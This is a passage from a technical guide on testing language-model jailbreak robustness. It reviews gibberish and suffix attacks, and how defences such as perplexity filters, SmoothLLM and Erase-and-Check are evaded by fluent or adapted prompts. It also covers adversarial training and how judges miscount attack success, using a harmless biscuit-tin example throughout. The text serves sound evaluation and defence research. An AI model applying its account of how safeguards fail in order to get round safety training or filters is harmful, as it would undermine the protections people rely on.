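If nonsense can carry an instruction, it should be possible to use it to steer other behaviour. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, tested this on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. They looked for system prompts that had nothing to do with the questions but made a model answer correctly, answer incorrectly or always choose option A. Some prompts were coherent English on an unrelated theme, and others were gibberish. The table shows how often each kind achieved its aim:

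| Model | Correct: coherent | Correct: gibberish | Incorrect: coherent | Incorrect: gibberish | Option A: coherent | Option A: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32% | 29% | 81% | 82% | 68% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32% | 29% | 79% | 83% | 64% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33% | 36% | 79% | 76% | 70% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54% | 55% | 72% | 63% | 99.7% | 57% |

Batorski and colleagues conclude that gibberish can change a model's general behaviour but can't force a specific answer. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from the largest model. The three smaller models stayed close to the rates expected from guessing (25% correct, 75% incorrect) with both gibberish and standard prompts. On Qwen3.5-27B, gibberish led to 55% correct answers, compared with 41% for the best of several standard prompts. But the gibberish prompts kept a little English to specify the answer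 format, which may have caused some of the improvement. A prompt with only the English part would have been a useful control.

The second half is too strong as a general claim. Geiping and colleagues used nonsense to make a model output one exact series of digits, which is far more specific than choosing option A. The search methods probably explain the difference. In *Spurious Prompts*, a language model wrote the gibberish, and the researchers selected the best of a few dozen candidates per round using only the model's answers. GCG adjusts individual tokens and uses the model's gradients. The gibberish prompt also had to work for every question in the test, while each GCG string had only one target.

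So a jailbreak evaluator can't conclude from a small sample of gibberish that a model is robust to junk sequences. Batorski and colleagues leave open whether their method could produce jailbreaks.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The evidence best supports the explanation that safety training has a partial gap. The idea that the sequences encode a request fits the evil twins well, but it is unclear whether it applies to sequences that started from exclamation marks. Both explanations can be true, since a model might read a request in the nonsense and fail to refuse because it never learned to refuse requests in that form. There is little evidence for natural backdoors in the stronger sense.

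An evaluator could test all three explanations by running the same search on a model before and after safety training. Each harmful target prefix would be paired with a harmless one of similar length and similar probability without the junk sequence. If the problem is a gap in safety training, both should be about equally easy to force, and safety training should reduce success with readable requests much more than with junk sequences. If training has created natural backdoors for harmful behaviour, the harmful prefixes should be easier to force than the harmless ones.

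This comparison wouldn't reveal whether a junk sequence encodes a request. To test that, the evaluator could keep the sequence but make the model begin its answer with words that don't mention the topic, such as "Here is my answer". If the office chatbot still explained how to open the biscuit tin, the sequence must have conveyed the topic. If it wrote about something else, the topic had probably come from the target prefix.

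The evaluator should also replace the junk sequence with an ordinary greeting and supply the target prefix as the start of the answer. If the chatbot completes the explanation just as often, the junk sequence only produced the opening words. The ASR from junking would then mainly measure how easily an attacker can force the chatbot to write those words and how often it continues afterwards.

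## Testing defences that recognise the shape of the attack

In a suffix test, every attack prompt is a readable request followed by a short string of optimised tokens. The string is improbable as text, and it often stops working if a few of its characters change. A defence can target any of these features and bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero without making the model better at refusing the harmful request, so prompts that lack the feature still get through.

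Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August, traced the failures of six defences to assumptions of this kind. Three of the defences show how the features differ between attacks:

| Defence | What it relies on | In a reworded request | In a junk sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Improbable text | Absent | Present |
| SmoothLLM | A string that a few changed characters break | Mostly absent | Present in short sequences |
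| Erase-and-Check | A readable request that remains once the string is gone | Often absent | Absent |

Erase-and-Check deletes more and more tokens from the end of a message and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If someone sends the office chatbot "Explain how to open the biscuit tin without the key" plus a 20-token suffix, one version is the plain request, which the filter can recognise. The method provably catches a request with a suffix at least as often as its filter catches the bare request, as long as the suffix doesn't exceed the number of tokens it may delete. The proof doesn't cover messages in which the request never appears in plain form.

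### The model and the system around it

All three defences leave the model's weights unchanged and add something around it, so testing them measures the robustness of the whole system. The model's own robustness is how well it resists attacks when a user's message reaches it directly.

The two are easy to relate when the defence is a filter that only blocks messages. If F is the set of prompts that the filter lets through, then

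V_system(S) = V_model(S ∩ F) ≤ V_model(S)

where S ∩ F contains the prompts in S that pass the filter. A filter can't make a system more vulnerable. If it blocks every prompt made of a request and a suffix, the system is perfectly robust over that admissible set, however weak the model is. Over all the prompts a user could send, the same filter may change almost nothing, because fluent prompts can reach the same goals. The inequality doesn't cover SmoothLLM, which sends the model altered prompts that the attacker didn't write.

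### Perplexity filters

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested two perplexity filters on five open models from 2023. One filter scores the whole message. The other scores it in chunks of ten tokens and blocks it if any chunk is too improbable, so that a long readable request can't mask a short suffix. The researchers set each threshold at the highest perplexity found among the plain AdvBench requests. The whole-message filter let through at most 1% of the GCG prompts, and the chunked filter let through none.

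Both filters let through every AdvBench request without a suffix, because the threshold was chosen to guarantee this. They detect suffixes and leave it to the model to refuse the request itself. They also blocked an average of 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions. The researchers considered this too many and suggested sending flagged messages to other defences instead of discarding them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity. In that study's tests on prompt injections, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that wrote readable text.

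An attacker who knows about the filter can search for less improbable suffixes. *Baseline Defenses* tested this and found that the adapted prompts almost always passed the whole-message filter, but only about 20% passed the chunked one. The suffixes then worked no better than sending the bare request. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reports much stronger adapted attacks. Averaged over ten models, the adapted GCG reached an ASR of 24%, compared with 28% without a filter. An adapted attack that combines random search with a handwritten template reached 82%, compared with 89%. The filter stopped nearly all the prompts from the unadapted versions of these attacks.

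The paper concludes that the earlier low attack success rates gave a false sense of security, which would mean they were low largely because the search missed suffixes that would have worked. But the earlier, chunked filter was also stricter. It blocked 9% of ordinary instructions, while the later filter lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. A stricter filter leaves the attacker fewer usable suffixes, so some of the difference may be real protection, though it also blocks more users.

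In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a perplexity filter separated suffix attacks perfectly from natural prompts. Adapted attacks, however, had perplexities well below those of the natural prompts, so high perplexity no longer identified them. The forbidden output was only the word "purple", which is probably much easier to obtain than a detailed harmful answer.

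### Random character changes

The defence in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on adversarial suffixes failing when a few of their characters change. The paper tested GCG suffixes that succeeded on 98% of AdvBench requests with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in each suffix reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change.

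The defence makes N copies of each message, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in every copy, and has the model answer them all. A judge decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority. If r is the chance that a changed copy gets a harmless answer, the chance that the defence works is

P(success) = Σ C(N, t) · r^t · (1 − r)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N

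where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and r = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With r = 0.1, it works only 0.2% of the time. The vote therefore strengthens whatever usually happens to a single copy, so everything depends on r.

Robey and colleagues calculate r by assuming that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. A reworded request contains no string this fragile. For example, "I look after the office kitchen and the tin has jammed" keeps its meaning with a few typing errors, so r stays close to the model's own chance of refusing.

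The experiments partly support this. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's ASR to below 1%. Against PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, it only halved the ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across four models, it reduced PAIR's ASR by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. SmoothLLM therefore gives some protection against rewriting attacks, though the amount varies widely between models. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also describes character changes as effective against GCG and moderately effective against PAIR, but warns that they can make ordinary messages unintelligible. In one test of common sense, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed.

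Robey and colleagues also designed a version of GCG to attack SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary version. This adaptive attack used knowledge of the defence to improve its search, but it still searched only for suffixes. An attacker who knew that SmoothLLM breaks suffixes could stop using them.

Random character changes can also help an attacker. Best-of-N succeeds if just one altered version of a request works, whereas SmoothLLM stops an attack only if it fails on most of the altered versions. Changes that break a suffix may sometimes get a request with no suffix past the model's refusal.

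### An audit with fluent prompts

Pratap and colleagues tested defences against "semantic attacks", which they define as prompts in fluent language, with perplexity in the ordinary range, that contain no short piece whose removal would neutralise them. Their 100 prompts came mostly from more than 40 public sources, and many use role play or invented scenarios. They sent the prompts to six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, without a defence and then with each of five defences.

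Besides the defences in the first table, they included two that also make several copies of a message and take a vote. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some tokens and has the model fill them in, while Semantic Smoothing paraphrases each copy.

| Defence | Mean ASR, six models | Phi-4 14B | Granite 4.1 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
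| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

No defence lowered the mean by more than three percentage points. The perplexity test flagged no prompts at any of five thresholds, although a separate token-ratio rule in the same filter blocked 27% of the records. Erase-and-Check gave the same mean whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt.

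The other four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so nearly all the evidence about whether a defence helps comes from Phi-4 and Granite. The results are also quite noisy. The measured ASR rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with Erase-and-Check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. A filter that only blocks prompts can't raise the true ASR, so these increases must come from something else, such as random differences between runs, judge mistakes or implementation details.

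Pratap and colleagues' most striking claim, that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, is therefore uncertain. Phi-4's ASR rose from 24% to 38%, which is statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but this is one of 30 comparisons, and one or two would reach that level by chance even if no defence had any effect. The evidence that Self-Denoised Smoothing helped Granite, where ASR halved from 56% to 28%, is stronger (p < 0.001).

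The perplexity filter and Erase-and-Check predictably failed, because they rely on features that a semantic attack lacks by definition. The audit adds evidence that semantic attack prompts are easy to find in public and still work on some recent models, even when nobody has adapted them to a defence. It also suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of defence, since four models with no defence resisted the attacks better than Granite did with any defence.

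The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. Pratap and colleagues tested it on attacks spread over four messages, and 42% of the 6,000 conversations ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the jailbroken conversations and 15% of the others. The researchers didn't run these attacks without the monitor, so the 42% can't be compared with the 13.3% in the table.

### Training on suffixes and on free prompts

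Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers generate attacks and train the model to refuse them, so the model may learn to recognise the attacks instead of the harmful requests they contain. R2D2, which was trained on GCG suffixes, resisted GCG far better than it resisted attacks that reword the request.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found the same pattern in newer methods. They argue that adversarial training can fail because it searches too weakly for the worst version of each training prompt, or because its training prompts cover too little of what people might write, and they think the second problem is the neglected one. These two failures correspond roughly to search error and restriction error in a test.

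Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to write the training prompts, as in the Inpainting attack. (David Lüdke worked on both.) For each of 100 requests from HarmBench, the diffusion model wrote 1,000 prompts that might lead to the harmful answer, and the researchers kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were training. Training then minimises

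E[ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) ) ] + λ · D

where y is the harmful answer, x is a prompt written to fit it, and δ is a disturbance added to the embeddings of x. The maximum picks the disturbance that most favours the harmful answer over a refusal, and training makes that answer less likely and the refusal more likely. D measures how far the model's responses to ordinary conversations have drifted from the original, and λ sets how much this counts.

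They tested the trained models on the 100 JailbreakBench goals. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, where the last column counts a goal as vulnerable if any attack succeeded:

| Added training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding disturbances | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Disturbances and GCG suffixes (MixAT) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
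| Free prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Free prompts and disturbances (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

MixAT again resists GCG far better than it resists Inpainting. DAT has by far the best result over all the attacks. On Qwen2.5 14B the gap is even larger, with 18% of goals vulnerable under DAT and 75% under MixAT.

However, DAT was trained on prompts generated by Inpainting, so Inpainting was not an unseen attack. The training and test requests were different, though some may overlap because JailbreakBench took part of its list from HarmBench. DAT's 32% may therefore overstate its resistance to free prompts in general, much as R2D2's GCG score overstated its resistance to jailbreaks. Free prompts from a different source, such as human testers, would be a fairer test.

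Results on GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N are better evidence of robustness to unseen attacks. Training on free prompts alone roughly halved the ASR of GCG and PAIR but barely affected Best-of-N. Most of DAT's resistance to GCG and Best-of-N seems to come from the embedding disturbances, which achieved similar results without free prompts. Adding free prompts to the disturbances changed the ASR of GCG and PAIR by four or five points, which could be chance with 100 goals. Free prompts therefore help against some attacks absent from training, but they help much more against the attack they resemble.

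More varied prompts helped. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of prompts per request from one to 16, the ASR of Inpainting fell from 54% to 22%. The model resisted 78% of the attacks when trained on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 39% when trained on the 16 least effective. The researchers made this comparison at an equal level of compliance with harmless requests, so extra refusals don't explain the difference.

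Extra refusals may explain part of DAT's improvement over the original model, though. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions, DAT lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 66% to 46%, meaning that it refused more of them. MixAT's score was also 46%, so extra refusals don't explain DAT's advantage over MixAT.

### Attacks designed for each defence

The evidence so far comes mostly from attacks that ignore the defence or adapt only within a narrow set of prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* tests 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them, using reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, gradients and human testers. Most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero, but the adapted attacks reached an ASR above 90% against most of the defences.

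Three of the 12 defences are trained models. One of them, built to resist prompt injections, had an ASR of 2% on a fixed set of attacks and 96% on adapted attacks. Another, Circuit Breakers, had an ASR of 100%, compared with 3% for GCG in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The other nine defences are systems around an existing model. For two that rearrange or mark the prompt text, the ASR rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. Of four filters based on trained classifiers, three let through more than 90% of the attacks and one let through 71%. The researchers checked the attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge are unlikely to explain these rates.

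Most of the defences target prompt injections, so the results for those are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. The attacks also differed from the originals in search method, budget and allowed prompts, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from dropping a restriction on the prompt. In a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human testers collectively succeeded in all of them, so even a strong automated attack can miss prompts that work.

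The researchers deliberately didn't limit the attackers' computing power, and they gave the search against the filters each filter's confidence score. Their results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort a real attacker would need. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. *Baseline Defenses* puts more weight on the computing power an attack needs, and considers a defence valuable if it greatly increases that amount. This increase matters when estimating how many casual users will get through. It matters less if one determined attacker can find a working prompt and post it for everyone.

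### When a filter makes a weak model safer

Testing a model without its surrounding defences can also understate how safe a deployed product is. A perplexity filter could block most of Rando and Vaiter's junk sequences while the model behind it remains vulnerable to them. A search adapted to keep perplexity low might find more sequences that pass the filter, as happened with suffixes.

A perplexity filter could complement training on free prompts by catching improbable text, while the training handles fluent text. An attacker would then look for prompts that both defences miss, such as suffixes adapted to the filter, so the combination needs its own test. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that stacking several filters didn't stop its attacks, but describes filters as still useful against unsophisticated ones.

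The system's score applies only where the filter is running. Pratap and colleagues point out that models people run on their own computers lack the moderation and abuse detection that companies add to their online services. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filter, so the relevant score for that model is the one measured without it.

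## Judging success when the prompt no longer states the request

A judge has to decide which answers count as harmful. In a fixed-request test, the prompt states the request, so the judge can compare the answer with it. A reworded prompt may change the request slightly, and a junk sequence contains no request that a person can read. In these cases, the evaluator has to choose what the judge compares the answer with.

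### Prompt, request or goal

Suppose an attack replaces "Explain how to open the biscuit tin without the key" with "Write a short scene in which someone gets into a locked biscuit tin." Here are two answers the office chatbot might give:

| Answer | Fulfils the prompt? | Fulfils the original request? | Reaches the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam worked at the lid until it opened, then took two custard creams. | Yes | No | No |
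| Sam slid a ruler under the lid, pushed the catch aside and took two custard creams. | Yes | Not strictly, as it is a story | Yes |

The new prompt is easier to satisfy than the original request, because a scene can show someone opening the tin without revealing how. If the judge compares answers with the prompt, a scene counts as a success whether or not it gives the method, so an attack could raise its attack success rate (ASR) with less demanding prompts. If the judge applies the original request strictly, neither kind of scene counts, because neither is an explanation. The judge has to compare answers with the goal to count only the scenes that give the method.

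Researchers usually give the judge the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues define success relative to the request before the attack changed it. The StrongREJECT judge, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), receives the original request and the answer. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also saw the original request. An attack then gets no credit for making the question easier. But the judge still has to decide how strictly to read the request. If the request asks for an article and the model gives the facts without writing one, the answer fails the request as worded but may still achieve its goal.

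When the prompt is a junk sequence, the judge can't use it as a reference for scoring the answer. Rando and Vaiter instead had their judge rate how well each answer fitted the target prefix, which is a reasonable substitute because the prefix restates the request. However, the search has already forced the model to begin with that prefix, so the judge should base its verdict on the text that follows.

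### Four outcomes of an attack

Even when the judge uses the goal, a single yes or no can hide large differences in what the attack achieved:

| Outcome | Example | Safety failure? | Help to the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prefix, then refusal | "Sure, here is how to open the biscuit tin without the key. Sorry, I can't help with that." | No, the model recovered | No |
| Repetition of the attacker's own text | The user pastes in instructions for opening the tin, and the chatbot repeats them | Only if the rules forbid the text itself | No |
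| Harmful text on another subject | The chatbot explains how to break into the tea cupboard | Yes | Not with this goal |
| Useful harmful detail from the model | The chatbot explains how to release the catch on the tin | Yes | Yes |

Repetition is the hardest of these to classify. When an attack succeeded in GCG's test on exact harmful strings, for example, the attacker learned nothing new. But a company might still object to its chatbot printing abuse, whoever wrote it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that where a company policy or regulation defines the forbidden behaviour, an attack should count as successful if an expert would rule the output a violation. Some repeated text would then count as a safety failure.

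An answer with harmful text on another subject shows that the model will produce something it should refuse, but not that it will help with the goal being tested. HarmBench doesn't count such answers as successes. An evaluator measuring how often safety training fails should record them separately, while one measuring how much an attacker gains should count only useful detail on the goal.

### Answers that comply without helping

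A model can also answer a harmful request without producing anything useful. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported ASR of 43% on GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had printed a shortened answer that seemed to be the start of dangerous instructions, but the full answers Souly and colleagues obtained were mostly empty or incoherent.

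Their judge therefore scores both the model's willingness to answer and the quality of what it says:

score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The scene in which Sam simply works at the lid might get 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing. These become 0.25 and 0.5, so the score is 0.375, below the threshold of 0.5 that later studies often use.

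StrongREJECT compared several automated judges, including its own, with the median ratings that five paid people gave to 1,361 answers obtained with 17 jailbreaks. Counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. HarmBench's judge and two versions of StrongREJECT's judge were all within 0.03 of the human average.

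This seems to conflict with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, in which people rated as harmless most of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. But the labellers saw only flagged answers, many from attacks that had produced thousands of answers. A judge can be accurate on average and still usually be wrong about the answers it flags. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags all 10 plus 1% of the harmless ones. It judges about 99% of the answers correctly, yet only 10 of the roughly 110 it flags are harmful.

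Souly and colleagues also suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin readily answers harmful requests, so they attributed any fall in its scores to worse answers rather than refusals. In a second experiment, they tested GPT-4o on 171 ordinary multiple-choice questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers most.

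Jailbreaks that reword the request may also have scored badly for another reason. The judge compared Dolphin's answers with the original requests, so if the rewording made a request milder, even a perfect answer to the new prompt would have scored badly. The Dolphin experiment is therefore a useful check on rewording. If a model that never refuses still can't fulfil the original request when given a reworded prompt, the prompt probably no longer contains that request, and a safety-trained model's harmless answer to the same prompt is weak evidence of robustness.

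### A checklist for each goal

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluation methods had no criteria specific to each request. Its benchmark has 200 harmful questions, each with a list of what a useful answer would contain, such as a necessary object or step. The lists have 4.3 items on average. For the biscuit tin, the list might include a tool that fits under the lid, the position of the catch and the direction to push it. The judge only has to check whether each item appears, and the answer's score is the share of items it contains. Because the list describes the goal, it works equally well whether the prompt uses a suffix, a reworded request or a junk sequence.

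Some of the methods Huang and colleagues tested had reported ASRs above 90% on earlier benchmarks, but the best reached only about 30% on theirs. These numbers don't measure the same thing. Their ASR is the average share of items covered, so an attack that obtained one item in three for every question would score 33%, while a judge that accepted any partial help could give the same answers 100%. The questions also differ, since they rewrote most of them and kept only those that models refused when asked directly. The fall from 90% to 30% therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the earlier successes were false.

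A separate test gives better evidence about judging errors. Huang and colleagues collected answers that had failed in recognisable ways and measured how often each judge counted them as successes:

| Kind of failed answer | No refusal phrase | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then refuses | 8% | 31% | 22% | 6% |
| Only restates the request | 88% | 64% | 17% | 5% |
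| Misunderstands the question | 73% | 22% | 39% | 7% |
| Garbled text | 74% | 36% | 11% | 4% |

HarmBench's judge did worst on answers that only restated the request, while StrongREJECT did worst on answers based on a misreading of it. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and an answer to the wrong question can easily be both. Both failures are a particular risk with free prompts and junk sequences. The error rates may be slightly too high for every judge, because a language model sorted the answers and a few contained some harmful information.

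Checklists can also miss real successes. If the chatbot describes a working method that isn't on the list, the answer may score zero. The lists also give every item equal weight, although one missing step may make the rest useless. Still, they produce consistent verdicts. Two experts who labelled 700 answers agreed with each other 93% of the time and with three language models 89% to 97% of the time.

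A more capable judge model doesn't remove the need for good criteria. *JailMeter* (2026) compared several ways of judging jailbreaks, with judge models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1. Under JailbreakRadar's criterion, an answer only has to be related to the original question to count as a success. JailbreakRadar's results became more inflated as the judge model improved, and *JailMeter* attributes this to stronger models amplifying the criterion's bias. *JailMeter* considers StrongREJECT biased in the opposite direction, because it requires answers to be both convincing and specific.

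### Scoring harm during the search

Wu and colleagues used a harmfulness score to guide the attack itself. They trained a small model, HarmSig, on 29,744 answers rated by three larger models, to score new answers from 0 to 1. They then ran the same search on 100 AdvBench goals against Llama-2-7B-Chat, changing only the score that guided it. According to HarmBench's judge, the attack success rate was 8% when the search favoured prompts that made "Sure, here is" more likely, and 59% when it used HarmSig.

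How likely a model is to begin with "Sure, here is" is a poor guide to how harmful its full answer is. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCG, because Wu and colleagues describe this likelihood as GCG's objective, but GCG's target prefix also repeats the request.

HarmSig scores only the answer, so it doesn't measure whether harmful text is about the subject of the request. ECHO, the attack that Wu and colleagues built around it, limits this problem by protecting the request's keywords. A free-prompt attack without such a rule could drift towards a different harmful subject and still get high scores. Wu and colleagues used separate judges for their final results, which makes it less likely that ECHO succeeds only by exploiting HarmSig's mistakes.

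Those separate judges sometimes disagreed. Under HarmBench's judge, success rates were similar on Llama-3.1-8B (80%) and Gemma-3-12B (82%), but the average StrongREJECT score was 0.86 on Llama and 0.70 on Gemma. According to Wu and colleagues, Gemma more often starts to engage with a request but gives little detail, which HarmBench tends to count as a success and StrongREJECT scores low. The two models therefore comply about equally often, but Gemma's answers would help an attacker less.

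Two people who couldn't see the automated scores also read 200 of the answers. They rated 70.5% and 72.5% as harmful, and HarmBench's judge rated 71% as harmful. The similar rates are reassuring, but the two people read only one answer per goal, while the main results take the best of 25. Taking the best of 25 raises the ASR on Qwen2.5-7B from 72% to 89%, and nobody checked by hand whether the additional successes were real.

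### False successes in a long search

Repeated judging matters most in a long search such as Rando and Vaiter's. Their 100,000 evaluations, in groups of five, make 20,000 steps, and the judge scored an answer from every step. If the judge wrongly passed one harmless answer in 10,000, and its mistakes were independent, then

P(at least one false success) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%

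A search that never found a harmful answer would thus have an expected ASR of about 86%. The measured ASR on Gemma was 52%, so false successes must have been rarer there than this calculation assumes.

One reason is that successive answers are often identical. The target model always chose its most likely next token, so it gave the same answer whenever a step left the sequence unchanged. If the 20,000 steps led to only 1,000 different answers, the chance of a false success would fall to about 10%, and with 200 it would be 2%. Similar answers also tend to fool a judge in the same way, which concentrates the mistakes in fewer goals. A success also required full marks from the judge on two scales, so the judge's false alarm rate may be well below one in 10,000.

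However, false alarms may be more common if the judge's verdicts guide the search, a risk that *A Coin Flip for Safety* also raises.

### Checking the successes

An evaluator can remove many false successes by generating new answers to the winning prompt and judging only those. At the same false alarm rate of one in 10,000, a prompt that doesn't work has a 0.2% chance of producing a false success in 20 new answers. One new answer would be too few, because a prompt that works may work only some of the time. At the 20% rate found for Best-of-N's successful prompts, 20 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The evaluator has to sample the model's tokens with some randomness, since otherwise the model will repeat the original answer.

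Generating new answers doesn't help if a prompt reliably produces text that the judge misclassifies. A second judge not used in the search can catch some of these cases, especially if it works differently, such as by using a checklist. Chouldechova and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the best of several answers to a prompt. In one, the same judge chose the answer and decided whether it was a success. In the other, a separate scorer chose the answer and the judge then classified it. The second method gives the judge only one chance per goal to count a failure as a success, but it may miss some real successes if the scorer chooses badly.

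People should then read a sample of the flagged answers for each attack and each model, because judges' error rates differ between them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. If the ASR is 60% and people confirm half the flagged answers, the corrected figure is 30%. The corrected figure can be too low when goals have several flagged answers. If a goal has five, and each independently has a 50% chance of being harmful, there is a 97% chance that at least one is harmful. The study also suggests collecting several flagged answers per goal, so that the result depends less on a single mistake.

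The sample should include some answers that the judge didn't flag. Huang and colleagues found that automated judges sometimes missed harmful answers that came with safety warnings or an educational introduction, as answers to PAIR's prompts often did. Human labellers also need to know which outcome to look for. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to rate whether the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so their labels are better evidence of safety failures than of help to an attacker.

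For junk sequences, the evaluator should also run controls that can't genuinely succeed. For example, they could optimise a sequence for a harmless target prefix, such as "Sure, here is how to butter toast", and judge all the answers as if the goal were to open the biscuit tin. This control should use the same number of steps as the attack and the same rule for choosing the best answer. Any success would almost certainly be a false positive. Random sequences of the same length take less compute, but their answers may vary less.

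The controls should also include nearly empty answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted answers that were only punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. The judges in that study were checking answers to ordinary questions, so the rate for judges of harmfulness may be quite different, but measuring it takes little work.

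## Designing and reporting a test with several attack settings

Suppose the office wants to give its chatbot to all its staff and needs to know whether the training about the biscuit tin will hold. A single attack can't settle this, so the evaluator runs several kinds of attack on the same goals, with the same judge and comparable budgets. Five settings cover most attacks that consist of a single message:

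- A plain request is the benchmark's own sentence, sent unchanged.
- An optimised affix is added to that sentence, as in GCG.
- A reworded request asks for the same thing in other words, and its writer gets no feedback from the target model.
- A free fluent prompt can be any readable message, including a story or a role, and the search may learn from the target's answers.
- A free-token prompt is a junk sequence.

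### Stating the claim

The evaluator first writes down the claim to be tested, because the claim determines which settings the test needs and whether the filters should be on.

| Claim | What to test | Settings needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses explicit harmful requests | The model alone, with harmless requests as a check on excessive refusal | Plain request, optimised affix |
| People can't easily misuse the deployed product | The whole product, including its filters | Plain request, reworded request, free fluent prompt, and any optimised text that an attacker could find and type |
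| Safety training generalises beyond its examples | The model alone | All five, with at least one unlike the attacks used in training |

To support a claim about misuse, the evaluator should test the prompts that real attackers would try, using human testers as well as automated searches. Attacks that optimise arbitrary tokens matter less here, because the search needs the model's probabilities, which many products don't reveal. They matter more for an open-weight model, which the evaluator should test without its filters.

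To support a claim about generalisation, an evaluator has to know which attacks the developer trained on. R2D2 was trained on GCG suffixes, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that it also resists AutoDAN relatively well. AutoDAN was not used in training, but it aims for the same target prefixes as GCG. PAIR relies much less on those prefixes, and R2D2 is still vulnerable to it. The model may therefore have learned to avoid starting its responses with certain words. An evaluator can check this by running the attacks with new target prefixes.

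### Fixing the goals

The next step is to list the goals, which should stay the same in every setting. Each goal needs a plain request, a description of what a harmful answer would contain, and a reason why the model shouldn't give it. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found many that a model could reasonably answer, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. An attack success rate (ASR) on such a list partly measures how often a model answers requests it should answer.

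Small lists also make the ASR imprecise. Beyer and colleagues note that common datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often test just 40 to 159 of them, sometimes without explaining how they chose them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar requests runs from 42% to 58%, so two models with scores of 45% and 55% might not really differ.

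Beyer and colleagues also make a case for small lists of goals. An optimised attack can take hundreds of thousands of model runs per goal, and 50 goals are enough to show that an attack works if it nearly always succeeds, though not to rank two models with similar scores. An evaluator who can't run the full list should draw a random subset before running any attack and use that subset in every setting. Any tuning of the attacks should use other goals.

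### Matching budgets

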